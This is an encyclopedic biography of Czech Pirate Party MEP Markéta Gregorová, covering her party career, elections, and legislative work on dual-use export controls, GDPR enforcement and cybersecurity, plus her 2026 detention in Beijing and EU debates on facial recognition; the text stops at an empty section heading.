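# Markéta Gregorová: from Czech Pirate Party activist to Member of the European Parliament

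## What did Markéta Gregorová do before she entered the European Parliament?

Before her election to the European Parliament, Markéta Gregorová worked in software testing and marketing, sat on Brno City Council for less than a year and chaired the European Pirate Party. She was born on 14 January 1993 in Most, in the north-west of the Czech Republic, and belongs to the Czech Pirate Party, which activists founded in 2009 around digital rights, privacy and open government. She has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) since July 2019 and sits with the Greens/European Free Alliance (Greens/EFA), a group of Greens, regionalist parties and some others. The European Parliament's *Markéta Gregorová* lists her as a full member of the Committee on International Trade and a substitute on the industry and civil liberties committees.

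The European Pirate Party is an association of national Pirate parties, including some from outside the EU, such as the Icelandic one. It is not one of the political groups in which MEPs sit in the chamber. A group needs at least 23 MEPs from at least a quarter of the member states, currently seven, according to the European Parliament's *Poslanci zvolení v České republice* (2025), a guide to the Czech MEPs. The European Pirate Party has never had close to 23 MEPs, so Pirates who win seats join a group made up mostly of other parties.

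Only the European Commission can propose EU laws. A proposal goes to a committee of the Parliament, where one MEP, the rapporteur, drafts the Parliament's position and later leads its negotiators. Each of the other political groups can name a shadow rapporteur, who follows the proposal and negotiates the text on the group's behalf. The committee votes on the draft, often after amending it, and then the full Parliament votes. Most laws also need the agreement of the Council, where the national governments sit. A substitute member can work in a committee much as a full member does, but votes there only when a full member of the same group is absent. Gregorová is a substitute in the two committees that handle most cybersecurity and privacy laws.

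### The Pirate parties

The first Pirate party was Swedish. On 1 January 2006 Rick Falkvinge, a software engineer with no political past, put up a website announcing a party that would legalise file sharing, and he soon had the 1,500 signatures he needed to register it. Police raided The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, in May 2006, months after Falkvinge's website went up, so Tichánková (2020) can't be quite right to trace the party to that raid in *Česká pirátská strana a Pirátská strana Německa a volby do Evropského parlamentu*, a bachelor's thesis for which Gregorová answered questions in writing. The affair did bring in members, though. After a court convicted the people behind the site in 2009, the party had about 50,000 members, the third most of any Swedish party, and that summer it entered the European Parliament. A year later it had lost up to 60% of its members.

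The same verdict prompted the founding of the Czech party. On 19 April 2009 the programmer Jiří Kadeřávek posted an appeal on AbcLinux, a Czech site for Linux users, arguing that the internet was turning into a tool of control and manipulation. He called the Pirate Bay judgment the last straw. In two days the organisers collected the thousand signatures they needed, and the Interior Ministry registered the party on 17 June. The members of the preparatory committee first met in person at a restaurant in Průhonice, outside Prague.

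Most Pirate parties want to protect privacy from state surveillance, rewrite copyright and patent law, and keep the internet free. The Czech Pirates added reform of public administration, a balanced budget, direct democracy, medical cannabis and a campaign against corruption in public contracts. Pink and Folvarčný write in *The Czech Pirate Party* that the party has more participatory principles than its rivals, including holding its discussions on online platforms.

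### Education and first jobs

Gregorová went to the grammar school in Most and then earned a bachelor's degree in International Relations and European Studies at Masaryk University in Brno, where she studied from 2012 to 2016 according to her official CV. She also holds a master's in public administration and security studies from the CEVRO Institute, a private college in Prague, but the CV does not include it and its date is uncertain. *Z Brna do Evropy. Cesta vyšla dvěma Pirátům* (Lankašová, 2019), a newspaper article from the week of the 2019 European election, mentioned only the bachelor's degree. This suggests that she finished the master's after her election, though a short profile could also have left it out.

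Gregorová first worked in the private sector, in e-commerce, then software testing, and then marketing. In 2018 she was briefly a parliamentary assistant, and then she worked in public relations. She had been active in the Czech Pirate Party since she was a student.

### Work in the Czech party

Lankašová dated Gregorová's activity in the Czech Pirate Party to 2013, but Gregorová said in an interview after the 2024 election that she had been a Pirate for thirteen years, which would mean since 2011. She may have been a member or supporter before she held any post. She headed the party's international department from 2013, when she was 20, until 2015, and again from 2017 to 2019.

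The Czech Pirates had no MEP in those years and depended on Julia Reda, the German Pirate who sat in the Parliament from 2014 to 2019. Gregorová told Tichánková that the information Reda passed on from Brussels kept the Czech party as well informed as established parties with their own MEPs. Gregorová admired Reda's work on privacy and thought Patrick Breyer won the German Pirates' seat in 2019 because of what Reda had done.

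Contact with the Germans also revealed a disagreement about transparency. Czech Pirates keep open bank accounts, where anyone can see who gave them money, and believe donors agree to this by donating. They also have no objection to publishing state employees' salaries, because taxpayers pay them. Gregorová said German Pirates would gladly publish anonymised totals but found open accounts unthinkable, because an employer might hold a donation against the donor. She attributed this more to differences between the two societies than between the parties, and said she often debated it with German colleagues. The question is awkward for a movement that campaigns for both privacy and transparency. Gregorová thought privacy should give way where public money is involved.

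Gregorová first ran for the European Parliament in May 2014, when she was 21 and third on the Czech Pirate list. The party won 4.78% of the vote, less than the 5% a Czech list needs to win any seats, and announced that it would take the result to the Constitutional Court.

In 2017, when the party first entered the Czech parliament, she was its election manager. She told Tichánková that the party paid for opinion research, which it had not been able to afford before, and learned that after seven years many people did not know it existed. Those who had some idea of it were often wrong about its programme. She said the campaign therefore tried to get noticed with a prison bus, a very large number of volunteers and the party's own newspaper, *Pirátské listy*, and tried to look serious by releasing the financial part of its programme first.

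Gregorová thought this helped the Pirates escape the label of a single-issue party, but she did not give the campaign all the credit. She pointed out that it is fairly easy to start a party and keep it going in the Czech Republic, whereas French parties have to print their own ballot papers, at great expense. Scandals had also worn out the Social Democrats and the conservative Civic Democrats (ODS), and voters were looking for alternatives. Mikuláš Peksa, a physicist and fellow Pirate who later became an MEP alongside her, told Tichánková he agreed that campaigns built on data had mattered. He also credited state funding, which let the party build up reserves between elections, and the lack of any other liberal party in the Czech centre. Both were insiders looking back on a success, and neither could separate the effect of the campaign from that of the circumstances.

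### Brno City Council

Gregorová first won elected office in October 2018, when she gained a seat on Brno City Council, the assembly of the country's second-largest city. In the European election seven months later, the Pirates took 15.91% of the Brno vote, almost twice their municipal share. She explained to Lankašová that the Pirates, the Greens and the local movement Žít Brno had split the pro-European vote in 2018.

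After the election, Gregorová was due to take the culture portfolio on the city's executive board, a smaller body that a Czech city assembly chooses from among its members. She turned the post down and stayed on as an ordinary councillor because she disagreed with the coalition then taking shape, in which her own party was to govern with ODS, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats.

Gregorová worked on social housing as a councillor and described herself as one of the people who had championed it on the council. When she won her seat in the European Parliament in May 2019, colleagues asked her to stay for the council's June meeting, which was to deal with the issue, and she timed her resignation around it. Marcel Kolaja was the next Pirate in line for her council seat, but he had also just become an MEP, so it went to Monika Lukášová Spilková, a photographer who ran a wine bar.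 Gregorová's other public posts before 2019 were seats on a regional commission and on the supervisory board of the company that runs Brno's trade fairs.

### Offices in the European Pirate Party

National Pirate parties set up the European Pirate Party in Luxembourg in 2014. The party's *3rd Board* lists Gregorová as one of two vice-chairs for 2017–2018, under the Icelandic Pirate Oktavía Hrund Jónsdóttir. Peksa was on the same board. The party was small, and much of the work was clerical. At one board meeting that she chaired as vice-chair, she said she had been finding out whether the party could open a bank account in the Czech Republic, looking for hosts for the next council meeting, and working on the common election programme.

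She became chair at the council meeting in Reykjavik on 1 and 2 December 2018, less than six months before the European election. On the second day, according to the minutes of the European Pirate Party (2018), the delegates set aside an hour and a half for the programme, the campaign, strategy and the choice of a top candidate.

Her term ended in November 2019, after the next council meeting, in Milan. According to the European Pirate Party's *Nominated Candidates for PP-EU Board 2019* (2019), the Norwegian, Italian and French parties nominated her for another term as chair, but her own party nominated Peksa for chair and Gregorová for vice-chair. The European Pirate Party's *Meeting of the PPEU board 17.11.2019* (2019) lists Peksa as chair and Gregorová as one of two vice-chairs.

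At that meeting she took charge of a working group on projects and administration. Its tasks included changes to the statutes, a list of relevant elections across the EU, and a European Citizens' Initiative (a petition that can oblige the Commission to respond) to legalise file sharing for private, non-commercial use. The bank account was not yet settled, and the treasurer was preparing to fly to Prague to sign the papers.

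She remained vice-chair until November 2020. Some biographies, including one from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Greens, mistakenly list her as president of the European Pirate Party from 2018 to 2020, perhaps because they combine her terms in the two offices. The minutes of November 2019 contradict this, and Tichánková already called Gregorová the former chair in her thesis, dated 9 May 2020.

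### The common programme of 2019

The main work from Gregorová's time as chair was the common European election programme, a single platform for Pirate parties in different countries. She co-wrote it and had already worked on it as vice-chair. The parties signed it in Luxembourg in February 2019, two months after she became chair. Peter Freitag, the treasurer on her board and a member of the Luxembourg party, recalls in the European Pirate Party's *4th Board* that he organised the signing.

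The programme covered far more than the internet. Tichánková cites thirteen chapters besides the preamble, and only four are plainly digital: human rights in the digital age, open data, free software, and the principles of the network. The others include transport, farming and fisheries, health and social policy, international affairs, the environment, and a space programme. This breadth fits Gregorová's view that a narrow focus held other Pirates back. She thought the Germans in particular should look beyond a few subjects such as copyright and privacy, although she called these the core of Pirate politics and admired how well the Germans campaigned on them.

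In the programme, the Pirates called for subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should leave a decision to national, regional or local authorities wherever they can handle it better. They saw this as a guard against needless bureaucracy. In the environment chapter, they extended their ideas about open government to environmental data. They demanded that the public have access to the data and to the decisions that follow from them, that governments publish the data on their websites, and that the data come from an impartial source. They also wanted a wide range of independent scientists and the public to be able to take part in the relevant meetings.

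Alongside the common programme, the Czech Pirates drew up twenty priorities of their own for the May election. Gregorová ran on them from second place on the party's list.

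## How was she elected in 2019, and what did she do in her first term?

The Czech Pirates came third in the European election of 24 and 25 May 2019, with 13.95% of the vote and three of the country's 21 seats. ANO, the party of then prime minister Andrej Babiš, finished first with 21.18%, and ODS was second with 14.54%. Turnout was 28.72%, according to the Czech Statistical Office's *Volby do Evropského parlamentu 2019*.

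Gregorová was second on the Pirate list, between Marcel Kolaja and Mikuláš Peksa, who won the other two seats. Kolaja had studied computer science in Brno and had run for the European Parliament in 2014. Peksa sat in the lower house of the Czech parliament and had competed with Kolaja for the top place on the list, as Tvrdoň wrote in *Matadoři, skokani i úplní nováčci* (2019).

Czech voters can mark individual candidates on the list they choose, and a candidate marked by at least 5% of the party's voters moves up. Gregorová received 14,158 of these preference votes, or 4.27%, second on the list to Kolaja's 4.65%, according to the Czech Statistical Office's *Výsledky přednostního hlasování pro jednotlivé kandidáty*. No Pirate reached 5%, so the party's own ranking decided which candidates won seats. This mattered most to Peksa, who had fewer preference votes than Lukáš Blažej, the candidate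 below him. Gregorová would also have won a seat if preference votes had decided the order. According to the Czech Statistical Office, she was the youngest MEP the country elected that year, at 26.

### Why the Pirates joined the Greens

The Pirates went into the election without saying which group they would join. One of their candidates argued in E15's *Chceme izolovat ANO v europarlamentu* (2019) that this could be an advantage, because they might help found a new group and shape its programme. The existing options were Greens/EFA and the liberal ALDE, to which Babiš's ANO belonged.

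Gregorová and Kolaja flew to Brussels the day after the results. She told Lankašová they were talking to the Greens and the liberals were also an option. But she said the Pirates would not join any group that included ANO. Two days later Kolaja said ALDE had done nothing to withdraw its support for Babiš, who was then under criminal prosecution and accused of a conflict of interest over the Agrofert conglomerate. Babiš denied wrongdoing.

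Kolaja said in the European Pirate Party's *European Pirates participated in the Greens/European Free Alliance group meeting* (2019) that the Greens were also the group most willing to take up the Pirates' agenda. The Pirates wanted a moratorium on new surveillance laws and the immediate publication of the Commission's findings on Babiš. Gregorová said they had also asked for seats on the internal market, industry, trade and civil liberties committees.

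On 4 June Greens/EFA announced that the three Czechs had joined, along with the German Pirate Patrick Breyer and Nico Semsrott of a German satirical party. Agence Europe's *Greens/EFA group announces arrival of five new Members to expand their ranks* (2019) reported that the group now had at least 74 members.

The choice caused the Pirates difficulty at home. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Letter from Czech Republic* called Greens/EFA a problematic option because the Pirates had presented themselves as a centrist and sometimes even centre-right party. The foundation is close to Germany's liberals, who sat in the rival group, but it was right about the mismatch. Once the Pirates had ruled out sitting with ANO, though, Greens/EFA was the obvious choice, and Julia Reda had already spent five years there.

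### Committees and delegations

Gregorová told Lankašová that she wanted to bring the Parliament closer to people and to fight arms exports to crisis regions. She became a full member of the Committee on International Trade and a substitute on the Foreign Affairs and Constitutional Affairs committees. She was also a substitute on the Subcommittee on Security and Defence until December 2022, when she became a full member. By the end of the term she was her group's coordinator on the subcommittee, the MEP who speaks for the group there and shares out its work.

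She sat on the two successive special committees on foreign interference in EU democracies, which investigated disinformation, covert party funding and similar threats. Special committees write reports and recommendations but do not handle legislation.

She told EUobserver in *Markéta Gregorová, 30* that Parliament staff and lobbyists were sometimes surprised when she, rather than her older male adviser, offered a handshake first. She had faced more open prejudice about her age on Czech social media. She said her most important files were the dual-use regulation, the NIS 2 directive on cybersecurity, the Anti-Coercion Instrument against economic pressure from other countries, trade measures for Moldova and Ukraine, and the Chips Act on semiconductors.

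### The dual-use regulation

Dual-use goods are goods, software and technology that have civilian uses but can also be used for military purposes or repression. The EU has a common list of them, and a company needs a licence from its national government to export anything on the list outside the EU. The list mostly follows international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose roughly forty members, including Russia, decide by consensus.

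Surveillance technology became a political problem after the Arab uprisings of 2011, when journalists and activists found that repressive governments had European interception equipment and spyware. The EU added some of these products to its export control list, but new products could go unlisted for years.

In September 2016 the Commission proposed to replace the 2009 regulation. It wanted an EU list of surveillance technology, separate from the international ones, and a "catch-all" clause, under which a company could need a licence even for an unlisted product if the buyer might use it for serious human rights violations. Parliament adopted its position in January 2018 under another rapporteur, the German MEP Klaus Buchner, who sat with the Greens. MEPs supported the new controls, limited the human rights clause to surveillance products and asked for similar penalties across the EU. The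 national governments did not agree on their position until June 2019, and it contained neither the EU list nor the human rights clause.

Gregorová took over as rapporteur after the 2019 election. Because Parliament already had a position, she went straight into trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. She told EUobserver that this was challenging but valuable. She had to defend a text she had not written, alongside Bernd Lange, the German Social Democrat who chaired the trade committee. The negotiators reached a deal in November 2020, Parliament approved it in March 2021, and Regulation 2021/821 took effect that September.

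The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. If such a product is on the common list, the exporter always needs a licence. If it is not, Article 5 applies:

- The exporter needs a licence if the national authority has told it that the product is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.
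- An exporter that learns of such an intended use through its own checks must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.
- A member state can extend the duty to exporters that only suspect such a use.

The Commission must also publish yearly figures on licence applications for surveillance products, including the destinations and the decisions.

Parliament got a human rights clause that the governments had left out, but it gave up the separate EU list. Instead, governments can list products nationally, and other governments can choose to apply those lists to their own exporters. If all member states agree that a type of transaction needs a licence, the Commission publishes a notice to exporters. Parliament also failed to get common penalties, and licensing stayed with national authorities.

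Human rights organisations, including Amnesty International, Access Now and Human Rights Watch, called the result a missed opportunity in March 2021. They thought the definition was too narrow and the obligations on governments and companies too weak. Industry groups, by contrast, had argued during the negotiations that vague human rights criteria would make companies responsible for judgments that belong to governments, and that EU-only controls would shift sales to competitors elsewhere.

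Gregorová called the deal a win for human rights and stressed the new transparency, but acknowledged that conditions still differed between EU countries. Those differences are the regulation's main weakness. In December 2022 the Greek government confirmed that it had licensed the company Intellexa to sell Predator, a spyware program that takes over phones, to Madagascar. It had issued the licence in November 2021, two months after the new rules took effect. A wider definition would have made no difference, because the exporter had applied for a licence and received one.

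Parliament's inquiry into spyware concluded in 2023 that member states were enforcing the export rules poorly. The Commission published guidelines on Article 5 only in October 2024, three years after exporters had to start applying it. The guidelines explain how a company should examine a product's capabilities and its likely users.

The law was a partial success for Gregorová on the subject she had campaigned on. National governments decide on exports of conventional arms, so a trade regulation on dual-use goods was one of the few ways an MEP could change binding rules in that area.

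### Moldova and the South Caucasus

Gregorová's work on Moldova was less contested than the dual-use regulation, which had taken almost five years to pass. She drafted the Parliament's reports on financial aid and trade measures for the country, each of which passed in about three months. Moldova's economy had suffered from high energy prices and then from Russia's full-scale invasion of neighbouring Ukraine. In spring 2022 the EU approved €150 million in aid, with €120 million in loans and the rest in grants. That July it opened its market further to seven Moldovan farm products, including plums, apples and table grapes, because the war had cut growers off from their usual customers and transport routes.

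She was also vice-chair of the delegation to the Euronest Parliamentary Assembly, where MEPs meet members of parliament from the EU's eastern neighbours. Through a second delegation, she regularly met parliamentarians from Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia. Both delegations did diplomatic work and could not pass laws. The Heinrich Böll Foundation describes human rights and hybrid threats as her main subjects, with a focus on the South Caucasus and Russia.

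### The challenge to Ivan Bartoš

Near the end of the term, Gregorová ran for leader of the Czech Pirate Party against Ivan Bartoš, the deputy prime minister for digitisation, who had led the party for most of its existence. Bartoš was the clear favourite. The party's *Medailonky kandidátů do republikového předsednictva* lists twelve nominations for him and two for Gregorová. One of hers came from South Moravia, the region around Brno, which also nominated Bartoš.

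Her candidate profile emphasised foreign and security policy: limits on exports of arms and surveillance technology, disinformation, cybersecurity, and human rights under authoritarian governments. She then led the party's team on Europe, foreign affairs and defence. Bartoš's profile focused mostly on domestic policy, with digital public services and affordable housing among his priorities.

The party voted online on 13 January 2024, during its national forum in Brno. Bartoš won in the second round, according to Brno Daily's *Bartos Secures Re-election as Leader of Pirate Party Triumphing Over MEP Gregorova* (2024). Gregorová was his only challenger, as Willoughby reported in *Bartoš re-elected chairman of Czech Pirate Party*. The victory gave him another two-year term.

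He did not complete it. Prime Minister Petr Fiala removed him from the government that September, mainly over delays in digitising building permits, and the Pirates left the coalition on 1 October after 79% of members who voted online supported the move, Dębiec wrote in *Czechy* (2024). Bartoš resigned as leader after poor election results, and former Prague mayor Zdeněk Hřib replaced him, Pohanka reported in *Hřib replaces Bartoš as leader of the Czech Pirate Party*.

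## How did she keep her seat in 2024, and what is her role now?

Gregorová kept her seat in June 2024 because enough Pirate voters marked her name to move her above the party's lead candidate, Marcel Kolaja. The party won only one seat, which would otherwise have gone to him. She has been the only Pirate in the European Parliament since then.

In September 2023, party members had voted to put Kolaja first on the list and Gregorová second, followed by Zuzana Klusová, a regional politician from Moravia-Silesia, and Mikuláš Peksa, according to European Pirates' *EU elections 2024* (2023). All three sitting Czech Pirate MEPs therefore ran again. The party campaigned on digitalisation, corruption, tax havens and quality of life, and hoped for three or four seats. In two polls from late May, it had 9.4% and 12.1%, enough for two or three seats.

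The Pirate Party got 6.20% of the vote, less than half its share in 2019, on a turnout of 36.45%, according to Kurzy.cz's *Czechia has chosen new Members of the European Parliament* (2024). It received 184,091 votes, only about 35,600 more than the 5% threshold required. ANO came first again, with 26.14% and seven of the 21 Czech seats.

Gregorová received 23,388 preference votes, from 12.7% of the party's voters, well over the 5% a candidate needs to move up the list. When several candidates pass 5%, the one with the most preference votes takes the party's first seat, according to volby.cz's *Příklad rozdělení mandátů ve volbách do Evropského parlamentu* (2024). She had 65% more preference votes than in 2019, although the party's vote had fallen by about 44%. Her run for party leader in January 2024 may have made her better known among Pirate voters, but the election results can't show why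 they preferred her. At 31, she was again the youngest MEP the country elected, according to Fodor's *ANO wins European Parliament elections* (2024).

### The only Pirate MEP

Before the election, four Pirates sat in the Parliament, the three Czechs and the German Patrick Breyer. Anja Hirschel, who hoped to succeed Breyer, narrowly missed a seat with 0.5% of the German vote, according to the netzpolitik.org news article *German Pirates will not re-enter EU Parliament*. Germany had no minimum vote share for European elections, so small parties could win seats with less than 1%.

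In an interview a few months later, Gregorová said that being the only Pirate was "a little bit lonely". The four MEPs had made many decisions together with their teams, and dozens of people could help with research. Now she had only her own staff, though she could still consult her former colleagues and the party. She also felt responsible for the whole Pirate movement at the European level.

One advantage was that she no longer had to compromise over committees, which the four Pirate MEPs had needed to share out among themselves. She stayed on the trade committee and, with only one MEP's staff, took on the subjects of two former colleagues by joining the industry committee, where Peksa had sat, and the civil liberties committee, where Breyer had worked on privacy.

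She thought a small number of MEPs could still change a law if few others were interested in it. For example, she credited about seven people with changing the Parliament's position on Chat Control, the EU proposal on scanning private messages. An MEP without a large party behind her depends on finding such people in other parties and groups.

Volt, a party that runs under the same name in many EU countries, won five seats in 2024, and its MEPs joined Gregorová's group, Greens/EFA. She said a separate Pirate party should still exist because it gave digital rights a higher priority than Volt or the Greens did. In the Czech Republic, a joint list of Volt and another small party, SEN 21, had run against the Pirates and won 0.34% of the vote.

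ANO's membership had been the main obstacle to Gregorová joining the liberal group. ANO left that group soon after the 2024 election and helped found the right-wing group Patriots for Europe, but Gregorová stayed in Greens/EFA.

### Current posts

In April 2026, the European Parliament listed Gregorová as a full member of the Committee on International Trade and a substitute on the industry committee, the civil liberties committee, and the special committee on the European Democracy Shield. The special committee deals with foreign interference and disinformation, which she also worked on in her first term.

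She is also vice-chair of the delegations for relations with China and to the Euronest Parliamentary Assembly. She is a substitute on the delegations for Russia, for Belarus, and for Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia. Press reports from November 2026 still describe her as a member of the trade committee and vice-chair of the China delegation.

Most of these posts concern trade or the EU's relations with its eastern neighbours and China. In the 2024 interview she called Ukraine her first priority and said she had visited it twice in the previous month, in Kharkiv and at the eastern front. She wanted to use the trade committee to support the country economically and the industry committee to support it with ammunition. She also said China had been sustaining Russia's war economy for two years while the EU did business with China as usual.

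However, her two main files as rapporteur come from the committees where she is only a substitute. Substitutes can also lead the work on a law.

### Enforcing the GDPR across borders

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018 and is enforced by national data protection authorities. When a company operates in several member states, the authority in the country of its main EU office leads the case. For many large technology companies, this is the Irish authority. The lead authority prepares a draft decision, the other authorities concerned can object, and a board of all the authorities settles disputes they can't resolve.

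These cases can take years. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems and his organisation, noyb, filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR took effect, and the Irish authority announced its fines in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. One reason is that each authority follows its own national procedure, with different rules on what a complaint must contain, when the person complaining can see the file and comment, and how long an investigation may last.

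In July 2023 the Commission proposed a regulation that would change the procedure for cross-border cases but not the privacy rights. The Parliament adopted its position in April 2024 under another rapporteur, the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky. Gregorová took over after the election, so she had to negotiate from a text that someone else had drafted, as she had with the dual-use regulation in 2019. She had wanted to work on the GDPR, which she considered one of the best laws the Parliament had passed in ten years.

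The negotiators reached a deal in June 2025, and the Parliament and the Council approved it that autumn. It makes several changes:

- An investigation should take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases.
- Authorities can use a simpler form of cooperation for straightforward cases, with a limit of 12 months.
- Complaints have to contain the same information in every member state.
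- Both the company and the person who complained have a right to comment before the authority decides.
- An authority can close a case early if the company has fixed the problem and the person who complained does not object.

The new rules apply from April 2027.

Almost everyone involved agreed with the aim, but Schrems was appalled by the draft under negotiation, according to *marketa gregorova*, netzpolitik.org's archive of articles about her. He and noyb argued that it would complicate procedures and give companies stronger procedural rights than the people complaining about them, and pointed out that some countries already had much shorter deadlines. noyb threatened to challenge the law in court.

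The deadlines are a clear improvement on cases like the one against Facebook, since even the longest investigation should end within 27 months. But they could be a step back for people in countries where authorities already had to act within a few months. How much the law helps will depend on whether authorities keep to the limits and whether they treat 15 months as the maximum or the normal length of a case.

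### The Cybersecurity Act 2

Gregorová's other main file is the Cybersecurity Act 2, which the Commission proposed in January 2026 to replace the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The 2019 law gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a permanent mandate. It also set up a system of European certificates that companies can use to show that a product or service meets a certain level of security. The certificates are voluntary unless another law requires them.

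The system has been slow to produce results. The first certification scheme, for products such as chips and smart cards, was ready only in 2024. A scheme for cloud services stalled in a dispute over whether the highest level should be open to providers subject to the laws of non-EU countries such as the United States. Under the Commission's proposal, ENISA would normally have 12 months to prepare a scheme. Companies could also have their overall security certified and use the certificate as evidence that they comply with other EU cybersecurity laws.

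The more disputed part concerns suppliers. In 2020 the EU and its member states agreed on measures to secure 5G mobile networks, including limits on high-risk suppliers, but each government decided whether to apply them. By June 2023 only ten governments had restricted or excluded suppliers, and the Commission was urging the others to act against the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

The new proposal would move part of this decision to the EU. The Commission could identify countries that pose a serious cybersecurity risk, and companies controlled by those countries could then count as high-risk suppliers. The EU could restrict the use of these suppliers' equipment in 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport and health. Once a list of high-risk suppliers is published, mobile operators would have 36 months to remove those suppliers' equipment from the key parts of their networks.

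Huawei objected that the EU would exclude companies based on their country of origin rather than technical evidence, and said this would break the EU's own legal principles and its obligations under world trade rules. The Chinese government called the plan protectionist. European telecoms operators warned about the cost of replacing equipment that already works.

The technical objection has some force, because certification can test a product, and a product from a high-risk supplier might well pass. But a one-time test doesn't show what the supplier might do later through a software update or under pressure from its government. The proposal treats that as a separate risk, which puts a political judgment about other countries into a cybersecurity law. Gregorová was worried about Europe's dependence on China before she had this file, so she was not a neutral choice to lead the work on it.

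### Detention at Beijing airport

On 26 October 2026 Gregorová flew to Beijing with an official Parliament delegation for a four-day visit, and Chinese border police detained her at the airport. "Five police officers surrounded me," she said in a statement published in Czech by Respekt in *Europoslankyně Gregorová žádá Čínu o vysvětlení svého zadržení v Pekingu* (2026). She said they took her diplomatic passport, forbade her to use her phone and held her for about an hour and a half without telling her why.

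These details come from her own account. Engin Eroglu, the German MEP who chairs the China delegation, stayed with her during the check, according to ta3's *Českú europoslankyňu zadržali po prílete do Pekingu* (2026), and later signed a letter asking China to explain the detention. This supports her claim that the police held her, though not necessarily every detail. She was the only person they stopped in the delegation, which had twelve members according to Respekt and fifteen according to ta3.

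Gregorová told reporters she still did not know the reason. She thought an administrative error was very unlikely and intimidation was possible, and suggested the timing might be related to a Chinese citizen suspected of spying in the Czech Republic. She was probably referring to the journalist Yang Yiming, who was in Czech custody awaiting trial in July, according to HNonline.sk's *Česko potvrdilo zadržanie svojho občana v Číne, obvinenie nie je jasné* (2026). China had been holding a Czech businessman since the end of June on suspicion of endangering national security and was investigating him. AsiaOne's *Czech citizen detained in China faces espionage investigation* (2026) reported that the two countries' spying claims against each other threatened a recent improvement in their relations.

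Her own work is another possible reason, though it doesn't prove a motive. She is a public critic of the Chinese government, and IPAC's *Markéta Gregorová MEP* lists her as a member of the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, a network of legislators who want a tougher policy towards Beijing. She was also leading the Parliament's work on a law that could push Huawei out of European networks.

The visit was mostly about trade. Gregorová said Chinese officials offered more investment in Europe and more imports of European goods to reduce the EU's trade deficit with China, which she put at over a billion euros a day. She also described constant surveillance, with cameras in the streets and microphones openly fitted to the ceilings of the delegation's minibuses. The MEPs used specially prepared phones and the encrypted messaging app Signal, and avoided sensitive subjects in their hotel rooms.

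She asked the EU's deputy ambassador, the Czech embassy and the Chinese foreign ministry for an official explanation straight after the incident. More than three weeks later she had none, according to the Pirates. On 18 November she and Eroglu wrote to the National People's Congress, China's parliament. Domácí Politika's *Gregorová hrozí Číně stopkou návštěv v europarlamentu* (2026), which drew on material from the Pirate Party, listed their three questions:

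- Which authority decided to detain her, and why?
- Was her name on a list before she arrived?
- Will China guarantee that it won't treat European politicians this way again?

The letter asked for a written answer by 23 November, before the Parliament's next plenary session. Gregorová could not suspend visits by Chinese delegations herself, but she said that if no answer came, she would ask the Conference of Presidents (the Parliament's president and the leaders of its political groups) to postpone all such visits to the Parliament's buildings in Brussels and Strasbourg until China gave a satisfactory explanation.

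The Parliament had taken a stronger step against China before. After Beijing sanctioned five MEPs in 2021, the Parliament refused to consider an EU-China investment agreement while the sanctions were in force. China lifted the sanctions on MEPs only in 2025. In that dispute, the Chinese government had publicly acted against several members, whereas Gregorová was alone and the police let her go the same day.

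That December, two German MEPs, one of them the chair of the internal market committee, also made new accusations against China after reports that it had pressured MEPs before trips to Taiwan, according to *EU-Abgeordnete erheben schwere Vorwürfe gegen China* (2026).

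## What has she done and said about surveillance and AI?

Gregorová has represented Greens/EFA in two disputed negotiations on surveillance and AI. On Chat Control, she has tried to limit the scanning of private messages to suspects identified by a judicial authority. On the AI omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's AI law, she pushed for a ban on tools that make fake nude images and opposed exemptions for companies. During Gregorová's first term, a colleague led the group's campaign against facial recognition in public places.

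### Biometric mass surveillance

Biometric mass surveillance means identifying or tracking people in public by face, gait or other bodily traits without individual suspicion. Facial recognition software turns each passing face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watch list. Police can do this live or on recorded footage.

The German Pirate Patrick Breyer coordinated the Greens/EFA campaign for a ban, according to Statewatch (2021). The Parliament moved towards the same position in two non-binding reports. The first, passed in January 2021 by 364 votes to 274, only asked the Commission to assess the consequences of a moratorium on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *New European Parliament guidelines for AI and facial recognition invite moratorium consideration*. The second, that October, called for a ban on police use of biometric data that leads to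 mass surveillance in public places. Breyer was the group's shadow rapporteur on the October report, according to Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021).

Gregorová sat in the same group, but that doesn't show which exceptions to a ban, if any, she would have accepted. Her main work on surveillance technology in those years concerned exports.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, defended facial recognition as a way to look for missing children and criminal suspects. Breyer replied that the technology wrongly reported large numbers of innocent people and discriminated against under-represented groups. He said that with error rates of up to 99%, it couldn't count as a targeted search.

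Even fairly accurate software can produce a figure that high, because almost nobody who walks past a camera is on the watch list. Suppose a system scans 100,000 people, one of whom is wanted, and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It will produce about 100 false alerts and at most one correct one, so at least 99% of its alerts will be wrong. Police can limit the harm by checking an alert before they act on it, but the system still has to scan everyone to find one person.

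In 2023 the Parliament included a ban in its position on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Amnesty International UK welcomed this as a landmark decision. National governments wanted exceptions for the police, and the final law of 2024 has several:

- **Live facial recognition:** The Act bans police from using it in public places, except to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority has to approve each use, although in urgent cases the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions.
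- **Retrospective facial recognition:** The Act allows it but treats it as high-risk. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect need approval from a judicial or administrative authority, which they must request within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need it for the first identification of a possible suspect from evidence directly linked to the crime.
- **Face databases:** The Act bans companies and authorities from building them by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.

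The exceptions for live use cover both of von der Leyen's examples, at least for serious crimes. Amnesty International called the lack of a full ban a "hugely missed opportunity". A judge's approval ensures the police have a reason to look for a particular person, but Breyer's objection still applies because the cameras also scan everyone else.

### The AI omnibus

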